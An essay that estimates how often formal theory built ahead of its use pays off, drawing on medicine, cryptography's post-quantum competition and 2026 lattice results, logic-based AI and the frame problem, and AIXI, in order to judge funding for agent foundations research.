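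Medicine is a loose comparison for other reasons. A new drug has to be safe as well as effective, trials are expensive, and regulators can reject it, whereas an engineer can use a theorem immediately. On the other hand, the 101 articles were unusually promising because they came from top journals and stated an application, while most papers in pure mathematics have no stated application. It is hard to say which difference is larger.

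The reason for the failures may be more relevant than the rate. In *Materializing research promises* (2004), Ioannidis suggests that the failures arose because laboratory scientists had studied one or a few biological pathways at a time, while common diseases involve dozens or hundreds of genes. He notes that many people blame poor links between laboratories and clinics. If his explanation is right, many of the findings were correct about a simplified disease that no patient had. Critics of agent foundations worry that its theorems are likewise true of ideal agents but irrelevant to the AI systems people build.

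### The argument under Altair's essay

In August 2025, commenters argued about these questions under Altair's essay on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers publish. The anonymous critic described a "huge selection effect" in how people remember mathematics. A theory that unexpectedly became useful makes a good story, and people don't tell stories about the others. The critic believes the great majority of pure mathematics will never have a practical use.

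The critic also attacked the idea that elegance is a sign of usefulness. Physicists describe the world with short and beautiful equations, but infinitely many other short and beautiful equations describe nothing. Someone who knows that a simple law exists still has to find out which one it is, and physicists did so by observing and experimenting. Einstein is supposed to have said that general relativity would be correct even if Arthur Eddington's measurements contradicted it. The critic replied that this is one memorable story, and that people who tried to do difficult science without testing their ideas almost always failed.

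Aysja agreed that there are selection effects but pointed out that people forget most experiments too, and nobody concludes from this that experimenting is a bad method. Aysja also thought that concepts from philosophical and mathematical thinking account for a very large share of all scientific progress, so the successes are valuable enough that such work looks good even on the outside view.

The critic answered that forgotten experiments show the method working, because scientists threw out the ideas that failed. A researcher who only proves theorems could work for years without discovering that the theorems are about the wrong thing. The critic added that most of aysja's examples were thought experiments rather than mathematics, and that scientists later tested and corrected those theories.

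Altair thought the critic had gone too far. By "experiments" Altair meant things like running code on AI models, and the work includes constantly worrying about whether assumptions match reality. But Altair also said that even more work is lost before it becomes a theorem than after. A success rate estimated from published papers therefore uses too small a denominator.

The critic is right about the selection effect, and Rowlett's list is a good example of it, but the critic's stronger claims go beyond the evidence. The history of quaternions shows that nobody can know a piece of mathematics will never find a use. The critic also gives no count to support the claim that untested theory almost always fails. The selection effect means that the remembered cases overstate the success rate, but we can't tell from it by how much.

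Aysja's comparison with experiments is only partly convincing. An experimenter usually finds out when an idea fails, while a mathematician may not find out that a theorem is irrelevant. The difference is smaller than the critic suggests, though, because other scientists often never hear about the experimenter's failure. Ioannidis writes that leaving negative results unpublished may be the rule in basic science, and that researchers then waste money pursuing the same failed ideas.

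Aysja's argument about value is stronger. Suppose a thousand mathematical programs cost $1 million each and only one succeeds, but it is worth $10 billion. The average program returns $10 million, ten times its cost, even though 99.9% of them fail. A funder who looked only at the success rate would reject them all.

However, the calculation still depends on how many programs were tried. If there were 100,000 such programs, the same success would return $100,000 for each $1 million spent, and the funder would lose 90% of the money. We can't tell which number is closer to the truth from Aysja's claim about the share of progress, because that claim covers only the research that succeeded. If 40 of every 100 important discoveries came from pure theory, those 40 could have come from 400 attempts or from 40,000.

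Medical researchers have had trouble with this kind of backward count. In 1976 Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps reported that 40% of the articles essential to later clinical advances had no clinical aim, and people used the figure to argue for more basic research. According to *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?*, an article critical of animal research, Grant and colleagues repeated the exercise with a revised method, put the share of basic research between 2% and 21%, and called the original work "not repeatable, reliable, or valid". Even in a field with good records, the result apparently depends a great deal on who does the tracing. Aysja's estimate for all of science comes from a list of examples and is much less certain.

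### A rate and a lag for funders

These studies do not give a success rate for undirected mathematics, but they limit what a funder can reasonably believe. The 80% from patents is far too high as an estimate of practical use, because the standard is so weak and mathematics has fewer direct links to patents than any other science. The 1% to 5% from medicine is for findings whose authors had already promised an application. A funder would find it hard to defend an estimate above a few percent for the chance that a given line of pure mathematics will be in important practical use within 20 years, and the true figure could be well under 1%.

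The deadline lowers the estimate further. Suppose a generous 10% of theories eventually find a use, and those uses arrive at a constant rate. The table shows the share of all theories in use after 5 and 15 years, for a short and a long typical lag.

| Time for half of the uses to arrive | In use after 5 years | In use after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| 60 years | 0.6% | 1.6% |

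A funder who expects dangerous AI within five years should therefore count only about 6% to 16% of the eventual successes. Mathematicians have never had to work to such a deadline, so their record can't show how much faster they would go if they tried. Some of the lag also passed before anyone needed the theory. Quaternions, for example, were described in 1843, long before anyone needed to rotate objects on a computer screen. But AI developers may want a theory of agents as soon as a good one exists.

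Agent foundations also has a practical aim. Altair writes that the whole purpose of the research is to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. Researchers who choose problems for their usefulness should succeed more often than those who choose them for their beauty, but a specific aim also narrows what counts as success. Hamilton wanted quaternions for mechanics and optics, and they became useful in computer games. Pure mathematics gets credit for a use anywhere in science or industry, while a theory of agents that improved computer games and did nothing for AI safety would be a failure for its funders. The record of pure mathematics therefore underestimates how often researchers who try to be useful will succeed, but overestimates how often they will achieve one particular use. We can't tell from the record which error is bigger.

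In the medical study of 101 findings, the strongest predictor of a trial was some involvement by industry, and an author who worked for a company sped up the process about eightfold. Companies may have joined the projects that were already closest to use. Ioannidis thinks they mostly develop research they have been part of from the beginning and seldom pick up others' independent work. If AI companies behave the same way, a theory of agents is more likely to reach their systems when some of their own engineers help to write it.

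## What does the record of cryptography and other theory built ahead of its use predict?

Like agent foundations researchers, cryptographers want to guarantee a system's safety before they know who will attack it or how. For most of history, nobody could even state such a guarantee. People designed a cipher, used it until an enemy broke it, and designed another.

Claude Shannon published an exact definition of secrecy in 1949. A cipher has perfect secrecy if an eavesdropper who sees the encrypted message learns nothing about the original, even with unlimited computing power. Shannon proved that this is possible, but only if the secret key is at least as long as all the messages it protects. A bank can't deliver a fresh key of that length for every transaction, so the definition, though correct, had little commercial use. But the proof did show later researchers that they would have to give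 up perfect secrecy to use shorter keys.

In *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976), Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman sought to protect the computer networks they expected, but only against attackers with a realistic amount of computing time. They proposed public-key encryption, in which anyone can lock a message with a published key but only the holder of a matching private key can unlock it. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published the first fully practical scheme, RSA, in 1978. Its security probably depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, which people have studied for about 350 years, according to computer scientist Steven Bellovin's SMBlog post *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). RSA was already available when the commercial internet began in 1994.

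### How "secure" became exact

The original RSA has a simple weakness. Suppose an investor encrypts either "buy" or "sell" with a stockbroker's public key. An eavesdropper who can't decrypt the message can still encrypt both words with the same key and see which result matches the investor's message.

In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published a definition of security that rules this out. Cryptographers now usually describe it as a game:

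1. The broker creates a pair of keys and publishes one of them.
2. An attacker chooses two messages of the same length.
3. The investor tosses a coin to pick one of the messages, encrypts it and shows the attacker the result.
4. The attacker guesses which message it was.

A random guess is right half the time, and the attacker's advantage is the amount by which the chance of a right guess exceeds one half. The scheme is secure if every efficient attacker's advantage is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*², 1/*n*³ and so on as the key length *n* grows. "Efficient" means the same as it does for the traders in logical induction. The original RSA fails completely because it always encrypts the same message in the same way, so a secure scheme has to include some randomness.

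Goldwasser and Micali's own scheme encrypts one binary digit at a time. In a toy version, the broker multiplies 7 by 11 and publishes the product, 77, and the number 6 as the key. To send a 0, the investor squares a random number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 77. To send a 1, the investor also multiplies the square by 6 before dividing. If the random number is 10, a 0 becomes 23 and a 1 becomes 61. The broker, who knows the factor 7, divides the number received by 7 and reads a 0 if the remainder is one that a square can leave. Here 23 leaves 2, as 3² = 9 does, while 61 leaves 5, which no square does, so the broker reads it as a 1. When the public number has hundreds of digits, nobody knows a fast way to tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1 without the factors.

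The definition makes it possible to prove a theorem about this scheme. Suppose an attacker could guess correctly 60% of the time, whichever digit the investor sent. Someone who wants to know which kind of number *x* is could multiply *x* by a random square, which doesn't change its kind, and show the attacker the result as if it were an encrypted digit. After 101 tries with fresh random squares, the majority guess would be right about 98% of the time. The attacker would then solve a problem in number theory that mathematicians believe is hard. If they are right, no such attacker exists.

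This is called provable security, and the proof always depends on a definition and an assumption. The scheme was impractical, since with a modern key length it would turn each digit into about 2,000. The definition lasted much longer, and cryptographers judge today's standards by a stronger version of the same game. Supporters of logical induction could hope for the same, with engineers relying on the criterion but never running the algorithm. But Goldwasser and Micali had an advantage, because anyone could see what was wrong with a scheme that revealed whether the investor was buying or selling.

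### Broken schemes and wrong models

Another early public-key scheme was based on the knapsack puzzle, which is to find the numbers on a list that add up to a given total. No known method solves every such puzzle quickly. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Hellman published a scheme that disguised an easy list as a hard one. Shamir found a fast way to remove the disguise in 1982, and in 1984 Ernest Brickell broke a strengthened version and won $1,000 that Merkle had offered. Cryptographers later broke most of the other knapsack schemes. Nobody had proved that breaking a knapsack scheme required solving the general puzzle, which is still hard.

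Proofs can fail too. Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes collected examples in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004). Some proofs contain mistakes. In 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in a seven-year-old proof for a popular way of preparing messages for RSA. Other cryptographers then repaired it for RSA.

Other proofs are valid but guarantee very little. Suppose the hard problem takes 2⁸⁰ steps, and the proof turns any attacker into a solver that runs 2⁶⁰ times as long. The proof then guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2²⁰ steps, about a million, which a laptop can do in a moment.

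A proof can also use a model that leaves out what real attackers do. Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023) describes a simple program for RSA signatures that performs an extra multiplication for every 1 in the secret key. An attacker who can time the program precisely can learn about the key, however hard factoring is.

The theorist Oded Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that Koblitz and Menezes had misunderstood the purpose of theoretical research in cryptography. Defenders of provable security also argue that a proof narrows the search for weaknesses, because an attacker must either defeat the proof's assumption or do something its model doesn't cover. History partly supports them. In 1991 Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon defined security against attackers who can send altered messages and learn from the responses. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher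 used such an attack against web server encryption, whose designers had not required that level of security.

Koblitz and Menezes are right that a theorem can create false confidence, but their examples don't show that engineers would do better without theorems. Their point about models is the most serious for agent foundations. Cryptographers often learned that a definition was incomplete when somebody broke a system, and they could then fix it, but researchers who hope to prevent a catastrophe can't count on a second attempt.

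### A competition with a full list of entrants

In 1994 Peter Shor found a method by which a large quantum computer could factor numbers quickly and so break RSA. In 2016, before anyone had built such a computer, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers to submit schemes that would resist one, and encouraged everyone to attack the submissions. A NIST official told HPCwire (2024) that the work had to be finished 10 to 15 years in advance, because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them later.

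| Stage | Number of schemes |
|---|---|
| Submitted by November 2017 | 82 |
| Accepted for the first round | 69 |
| Second round, 2019 | 26 |
| Third round, 2020 | 15 |
| Selected in 2022 | 4 |
| Selected in 2025 | 1 more |

NIST published standards for three of the selected schemes in August 2024, according to FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks*.

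Some entries were broken despite long scrutiny. Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, was a third-round finalist when Ward Beullens broke its smallest version in a weekend on a laptop in February 2022. That July, NIST kept an encryption scheme called SIKE for further study. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. Their attack was an unexpected application of a 1997 theorem in pure mathematics.

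NIST selected 5 of the 69 schemes accepted into its competition, or 7%. If success means only that nobody has found a serious weakness, the rate is much higher. Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer with entries in the competition, counted in 2023 that attacks had brought nearly half of the 69 below their intended minimum strength. If the unit is a mathematical family, the rate is 60%, because three of the five main families (lattices, codes and hash functions) produced a selected scheme. If the unit is the competition as a whole, it succeeded.

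For a funder, the 7% is probably the most useful of these figures. Each submission took a team several years, which is about the size of a research grant, and a scheme has to be used, as well as unbroken, to protect anyone. But NIST wanted only a few winners and turned down some sound schemes because they were slow or had long keys, so the figure understates how often the theory worked.

The list of submissions also overstates the chances of earlier, less developed ideas, because it leaves out everything cryptographers tried and abandoned in the two decades before. Every entrant started with an agreed definition of security, while a proposal in agent foundations usually has to supply its own definition. A funder would therefore need a special reason to give such a proposal more than a 7% chance of reaching wide use.

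### The lattice results of November 2026

The competition's results are still open to revision. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. An internal Claude model discovered their results, and AI models wrote machine-checked proofs of them, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

A lattice is a regular grid of points. In the hundreds of dimensions used here, finding the grid point nearest to a given position is very hard. Two of the three published standards, ML-KEM for encryption and ML-DSA for signatures, use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic patterns make the schemes more efficient. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the most practical attacks ignore these patterns and treat the lattice like any other. Anthropic's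 main result is an attack that uses a quantum computer to exploit the patterns.

The attack is quasi-polynomial, so its running time grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. As a simplified example, take a lattice component of size *n*. If an attack takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling *n* from 1,024 to 2,048 raises the work from 2¹⁰²⁴ steps to 2²⁰⁴⁸. If it takes *n* to the power of log₂ *n* steps, the same doubling raises the work from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹²¹. In the second case, making the components larger would add far less security.

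These simple formulas leave out factors that are enormous in practice. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of outside cryptographers, found that the new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of the two standards. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are still far out of reach. The new attack also gains its advantage as *n* grows, while the standards keep *n* at 256 and add components for more strength. CIRG still expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and doesn't know whether the improvements will threaten the standards.

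On December 3, NIST (2026) responded that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its standards. It told organizations to move to those standards faster, and Biometric Update reports that NIST will also retire the older algorithms sooner than planned. Anthropic agreed that the standards are strong but was more cautious about the long term. In its announcement, quoted in Zvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the company said that the results lower its confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raise its confidence in unstructured ones.

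Three of NIST's five selected schemes use structured lattices. If someone made the attack practical against all three, the success rate would fall from 7% to 3% (2 in 69). This is unlikely on present evidence, but any base rate for security research is provisional, because an assumption can fail decades later even if the proof that relies on it is correct.

A second AI result, from OpenAI in October, refuted an even more basic assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which theorists had used to argue that many problems have no fast solution. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm behind the main theorem tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

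The anonymous critic who commented on Altair's essay had anticipated this kind of result. The critic wrote that a proof of an algorithm's efficiency is less interesting if the constants are so large that nobody can use the algorithm. The same caution applies to logical induction's long-run guarantees.

The record may already contain failures that the public can't see. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and pose no immediate threat to the public, and they are keeping the methods secret. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that this leaves outsiders with little information to work from. SMBlog infers from the National Security Agency's new advice that some elliptic curves are weaker than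 experts had thought, and that AI has probably made no progress on factoring.

### Turing's machine and the quantum computer

Altair prefers a comparison with the theory of computation. He argues that people in Charles Babbage's era, a century before electronic computers, could have worked out the nature of computation without knowing about transistors, if the world had depended on it. Archimedes, in his view, could not have, because he lacked experiences that would have suggested a computing machine. Altair thinks people today have enough experience of agents. He adds that researchers already know the laws that govern AI systems, such as the mathematics of computation, and need to understand what follows from them.

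Turing's 1936 paper came out of pure mathematics. The first computer to store its own program ran in Manchester in 1948, and historians disagree about how much its designers and their rivals owed to the paper.

Quantum computing, which Altair also mentions, is a better precedent. David Deutsch described a universal quantum computer in 1985, and Shor's method followed nine years later. No one has yet built a machine large enough to run it against real encryption, but engineers have acted on the theory anyway. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) reports that in 2025 quantum-resistant encryption protected over 35% of the non-automated web traffic handled by the internet company Cloudflare. By December 2026 Cloudflare put that share at 73%, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*.

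This is the most encouraging case for agent foundations, but Deutsch and Shor could state exactly what the future machine would be able to do because physicists had already tested quantum mechanics for decades. Nobody can do that for a powerful AI agent. One commenter reversed Altair's description, saying that researchers can roughly predict what powerful agents will do but don't know the algorithms behind them, because nobody has invented those algorithms yet.

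Altair's essay also mentions the nuclear physicists who got chain reactions mostly right on the first try. Their success is a weaker precedent for work without experiments, because Enrico Fermi's team built and measured about thirty smaller piles of uranium and graphite before starting the first reactor in 1942.

| Theory | Date | Later use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's theory of computation | 1936 | Stored-program computer, 1948 | 12 years |
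| RSA | 1978 | Commercial internet, 1994 | 16 years |
| Elliptic curve cryptography | 1985 | National Security Agency recommendation, 2005 | 20 years |
| Learning with errors, a lattice problem | 2005 | Basis of US standards, 2024 | 19 years |
| Quantum computing | 1985 | No machine large enough to break encryption | 41 years so far |

The lags of 12 to 20 years are shorter than most of those on Rowlett's list, perhaps because people were waiting for the results, but these cases were also chosen because they succeeded. None of them would have met a five-year deadline. AI may shorten the lag for future theories, as the lattice papers suggest, but it may also bring the deadline closer.

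### Was computation unusually easy to formalize?

The anonymous critic suggests that computation is a special case and quotes Conor Leahy in support. Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, doubts that every idea philosophers find meaningful has a correct definition waiting to be found. In the 1930s Alonzo Church, Kurt Gödel and Turing defined computation in different ways, and their definitions turned out to cover exactly the same functions. This agreement is strong evidence that they had found the right concept. Researchers have several formal accounts of agents but no comparable result.

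Cryptography is a partial answer to the critic. "Secure" was also a vague word before 1982, and the guessing game turned out to be equivalent to another natural definition, under which an encrypted message does not help anyone compute anything about the original. So informal ideas other than computation can have good exact definitions. But cryptographers use separate definitions of security for eavesdroppers, forgers, attackers who can submit altered messages, and many other cases, and never found a single one that covers them all. If agency is like security, a funder should expect a growing collection of narrow definitions, such as one for an agent that does not resist being switched off, and should not wait for a complete theory.

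### Adversaries, attacks and users

Cryptographers had a clearly defined adversary. They could specify what an attacker sees and how long it may compute, then prove something about every possible strategy. Logical induction also has such an adversary, because its guarantee covers every efficient trader, but most of agent foundations does not. To define one for an agent with an off switch, researchers would have to state which situations the agent might face and what counts as resisting shutdown. They could probably do this for narrow problems like that one, but it is much harder for a general idea such as acting in human interests.

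Public attempts to break schemes are another reason for cryptography's success. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that such attempts by people with the best tools are the only thing that would make us trust cryptography more (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). Agent foundations researchers criticize each other's ideas online, but they have nothing like NIST's competition. A funder could create something similar fairly cheaply by asking for exact definitions and offering prizes for counterexamples, meaning agents that satisfy a definition and still do what it was supposed to prevent.

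AI models could do much of the searching. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports Anthropic's July 2026 announcement that one of its models had improved the attacks on HAWK, a candidate signature scheme. A few dozen definitions with recorded outcomes would also let funders estimate a success rate for agent foundations itself. However, a definition might survive every attack and still not describe real AI systems, so the contest would test only part of what a funder wants to know.

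Existing users will be the hardest of the three to get. The US government was already working on a public encryption standard in the early 1970s, before Diffie and Hellman published, according to NIST's *Strengthening Cryptographic Standards and Validation*. Today Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage use ML-KEM, as Ryan notes. No AI developer is waiting for a theorem about ideal agents in the same way. Some might become users if researchers produced a definition that engineers could check against current models.

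Users of cryptography also plan for it to fail. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, describes the field as designed around the possibility that it will become obsolete. CIRG recommends combining schemes that depend on different mathematics and building systems so that engineers can quickly replace any one scheme. A developer who built a powerful agent on a mistaken theory might not be able to replace it. AI developers would therefore need more confidence in a theory of agents than browser makers needed in ML-KEM, unless they also had safeguards that did not depend on the theory.

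## What does the record of earlier formal theories of AI predict?

Cryptographers defined safety for systems they could build and attack. Some AI researchers tried to define good reasoning itself, which is closer to what agent foundations researchers do. One group tried to write common sense down in logic, and another described an ideal agent with unlimited computing power.

John McCarthy, a founder of AI, began the logic-based research program in 1959 with the problem of getting to the airport. He proposed software that would store facts as sentences in logic, such as where the car is and what driving does, and search for a series of actions that it could prove would end at the airport. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003), McCarthy believed that nobody could program a machine to reason about a subject without a logical account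 of it, even if the finished program did not prove theorems. Soares and Fallenstein make a similar case for agent foundations, since they also want a formal account of the problem a machine is meant to solve.

In 1978 Patrick Hayes proposed an all-out effort to formalize everyday knowledge of the physical world. McDermott (1987) recalls in *A critique of pure reason* that Hayes suggested researchers could study this knowledge without writing computer programs.

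### The frame problem

Suppose a red block is in the house, and a robot paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. The robot's program has two rules: painting an object gives it the new color, and moving an object gives it the new position. The program can prove that the block is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because under these rules moving a block could also change its color.

The programmer could add a rule that moving an object doesn't change its color and another that painting it doesn't change its position. But most actions don't change most properties, so a program with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need almost 100,000 such rules. McCarthy and Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969.

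People instead seem to use the single rule that things stay the same unless there is a reason to think they have changed. Under this rule, if the robot moves the block into a pot of paint, the program has to withdraw its conclusion about the color. Classical logic can't express the rule, because in classical logic a new fact never cancels an old conclusion.

In 1980 McCarthy, Raymond Reiter, and Drew McDermott with Jon Doyle each published a non-monotonic logic, in which new facts can cancel old conclusions. For example, a student who usually meets an adviser on Thursdays can conclude that they will meet next Thursday, then withdraw that conclusion on hearing that the adviser will be away. McCarthy's version counts every change as an exception. A history is minimal if no other possible history has fewer of the same exceptions and no others, and a conclusion follows if it is true in every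 minimal history.

### The Yale shooting problem

Logicians then proved theorems about these systems, and programmers used default rules by intuition. Few people checked whether the logics gave the right answers to practical problems. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried a very small one at Yale. Their rules amount to the following, with a victim whom later writers called Fred:

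1. Fred is alive at the start.
2. Whenever someone loads the gun, it becomes loaded.
3. If someone shoots while the gun is loaded, Fred dies, and his death is an exception.
4. Apart from exceptions, whatever is true before an event is still true after it.

Someone loads the gun, waits, and shoots at Fred. At least one exception has to occur, because if there were none before the shot, Fred would still be alive and the gun still loaded, and the third rule would then make his death an exception. The rules allow two minimal histories.

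| Moment | Intended history | Unintended history |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Fred is alive | Fred is alive |
| After loading | Fred is alive, gun is loaded | Fred is alive, gun is loaded |
| After waiting | Fred is alive, gun is loaded | Fred is alive, gun is unloaded (exception) |
| After shooting | Fred is dead (exception) | Fred is alive |

In the second history, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, though nobody unloads it. This is absurd, but the second history has only one exception, just like the intended history. Only conclusions that hold in both histories therefore follow, so all that can be proved about Fred after the shot is that he is alive or dead. The puzzle depends on the wait, because if the shooter had fired immediately, the second rule would have guaranteed a loaded gun and Fred's death would have followed.

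Someone who reasons forward in time assumes that the gun stays loaded and concludes that Fred dies. The unintended history comes from reasoning backward, from the assumption that Fred survives the shot to the conclusion that the gun must have become unloaded beforehand. Hanks and McDermott found the same failure in all three of the 1980 logics, and it did not depend on how the logics represented time.

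Yoav Shoham and Vladimir Lifschitz were already working on repairs. Both added a preference for histories in which exceptions happen as late as possible, which leads to the conclusion that Fred dies. But Hanks and McDermott objected that this preference was now the real theory, and that somebody had found it by thinking about time, without help from the logic. They called the logical axioms "hopefully harmless decorations". The preference is also not always right. If a driver parks a car on Monday and finds it gone on Friday, the preference implies that the thief came just before the driver looked.

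*Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection*, the 1987 journal version of the paper, drew so many replies that Baker and Ginsberg, in their own reply, *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, found it "difficult to imagine what another one can contribute". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the technical problem as more or less solved, and credits a 1997 book, published 28 years after McCarthy and Hayes named the problem.

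The frame problem delayed the theory much more than the engineering, because most programmers had not waited for a solution. Their programs changed the facts that an action was known to affect and left the rest of the database alone, which McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. STRIPS, a planning program for a robot at Stanford Research Institute, worked this way in 1971.

### Why McDermott gave up the program

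McDermott had helped to invent non-monotonic logic, so his change of mind carried weight. In his 1987 critique, he argued that progress was slow because the logic program wrongly assumed that much of human thinking is deduction or something close to it. For example, someone who finds an empty soda cup and guesses how it got there is choosing the best of many explanations, none of which follows deductively from the facts.

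This undermined Hayes's plan to study knowledge without writing programs. If thinking were mostly deduction, researchers could test a set of axioms by working out what follows from them. Otherwise, they can't tell whether they wrote down the right axioms without a program that uses them.

Some logicists hoped to save the approach with a meta-theory, a second set of rules for deciding how to use the first. McDermott replied that such rules would differ for every problem. He concluded that if meta-theories can contain anything, "we might as well admit that we are programming after all" (quoted in Bobrow and Stefik, *Searching Beyond Reason*, 1987).

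Bobrow and Stefik, who built knowledge-based systems at Xerox, thought McDermott had not gone far enough. In their experience, experts often discovered what they had left out only when they saw a program make stupid mistakes. They called writing knowledge down without testing it "Aristotelian science at its worst". Their criticism also applies to agent foundations, because researchers who run no programs do not get such corrections.

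Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, agreed that logic alone is not a theory of thinking. Two agents with the same beliefs can behave intelligently or stupidly depending on what they want, so a theory must also cover preferences and plans. But he wanted researchers to formalize an agent before building it, since they could not learn what to build from programming alone. Agent foundations is closer to Doyle's proposal than to McCarthy's because it has always included decisions and goals as well as beliefs.

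In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), McCarthy pointed out that his group had already solved the shooting problem twice within a few months, and he promised that "we logicists will keep at it". He thought the only way to beat the logicists was to find something much better that wasn't itself a form of logic. He also bet that anyone who found another way to express common sense would end up reintroducing most of logic.

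Large language models look like the rival approach McCarthy had in mind. They can predict what happens to Fred without being given axioms about guns. McCarthy seems to have lost his bet, unless the networks turn out to use something like logic internally, but it took more than thirty years to find out.

A better argument for the logic approach is that formalizing a field takes time. *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), a note in McCarthy's files, observes that geometry, mechanics and probability each became part of deductive mathematics only after many years of painfully slow work. It is unfair to dismiss an attempt to formalize a field after ten years. But a funder who needs results by a deadline can accept this argument and still decline to fund the work.

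According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by the end of the 1980s probability had become practical to compute with and was clearly better than non-monotonic logic for many applications. Birnbaum (1991), in *Rigor mortis*, credits the logicists with showing that the content of an agent's knowledge is central to intelligence, but thinks they wasted this insight by concentrating on formal questions about deduction. Under their theory of meaning, a single contradiction made a whole collection of beliefs meaningless, though every real thinker has some contradictory beliefs. Logical induction avoids this problem because an agent's probabilities can conflict for a while and still be useful.

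The largest attempt to carry out the program was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984. His staff spent decades typing in millions of common-sense facts, such as that dead people stop buying things. Lenat expected Cyc to eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. It never reached that point, although it had some paying customers.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Of all earlier theories, Solomonoff induction is the closest to agent foundations. Solomonoff's ideal predictor favors simpler explanations of the digits it has seen, and it measures simplicity by the length of a computer program. A program *n* digits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra digit halves the weight. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the standard definition, where ℓ(*p*) is the length of program *p* and the sum covers every program whose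 output begins with *x*:

M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*))

The probability that the next digit is a 1 is M(*x* followed by 1) divided by M(*x*).

Suppose the predictor has received 0101 and only two programs fit. One is 10 digits long and prints 01 over and over. The other is 15 digits long and prints 0101 followed by endless ones. The shorter program has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight, so the next digit is a 0 with probability 32/33, or 97%. The real sum includes infinitely many programs. Some of them run forever without printing anything more, and no general method can identify them all, so no computer can calculate M exactly, though it can get closer by running more programs for longer.

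In 2000 Marcus Hutter added decisions to this predictor and called the resulting agent AIXI. AIXI uses the weighted programs to predict the future rewards of each plan it could follow, and takes the action with the highest expected total. AIXI would refuse a 10-cent ticket that pays $1 if the next digit is a 1, because the ticket is worth only 3 cents on average. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the theory the best current understanding of machine superintelligence in the limit.

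Shannon's tree of chess moves is also too large to build, but it is finite, and a programmer can cut it off after a few moves and still get a program that plays. AIXI is much harder to cut down. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built an approximation that learned tic-tac-toe and a small version of Pac-Man. The result was interesting, but the method was far from practical.

AIXI has had more influence through the people who worked on it. Shane Legg wrote a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence under Hutter and then co-founded DeepMind. As with Devlin's set theory, how much this matters depends on whether a funder counts trained researchers as a benefit. Legg might have started an AI company even without AIXI.

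Some of the problems that agent foundations researchers study also came from AIXI. AIXI considers only worlds that a computer could simulate, and no computer can run AIXI, so it can't consider a world that contains itself or another AIXI. Two AIXI agents could never learn to predict each other, because each starts by assigning zero probability to the other's behavior. MIRI's *Aligning advanced AI with human interests* lists a 2016 paper with a formal solution. It uses reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. The oracles answer at random where a definite answer would cause a paradox.

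*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) builds on this work and calls reflective oracles a landmark construction. Its agents predict their own actions along with the rest of the world. A world of similar agents has a shorter description than a world of different ones, so an agent that favors short descriptions will expect others to reason as it does. This reasoning offers a new approach to the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. The paper also shows that other theorists found one of MIRI's definitions worth using ten years later, though engineers have yet to do so.

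### Are language models approximating Solomonoff's predictor?

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* argues that engineers have accidentally built an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor. On this account, training a language model approximates Solomonoff's weighting of programs, and predicting the next word approximates his method of prediction. If this is right, the theory might help to explain today's systems after all.

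The paper also concludes from the theory that when a user shows a model a few worked examples before a task, the best choices are those the model predicts with the least confidence. Choosing examples this way improved text classification, mostly for smaller models. The application is real but modest, and machine learning researchers had long used the idea that models learn most from uncertain cases without relying on Solomonoff's theory.

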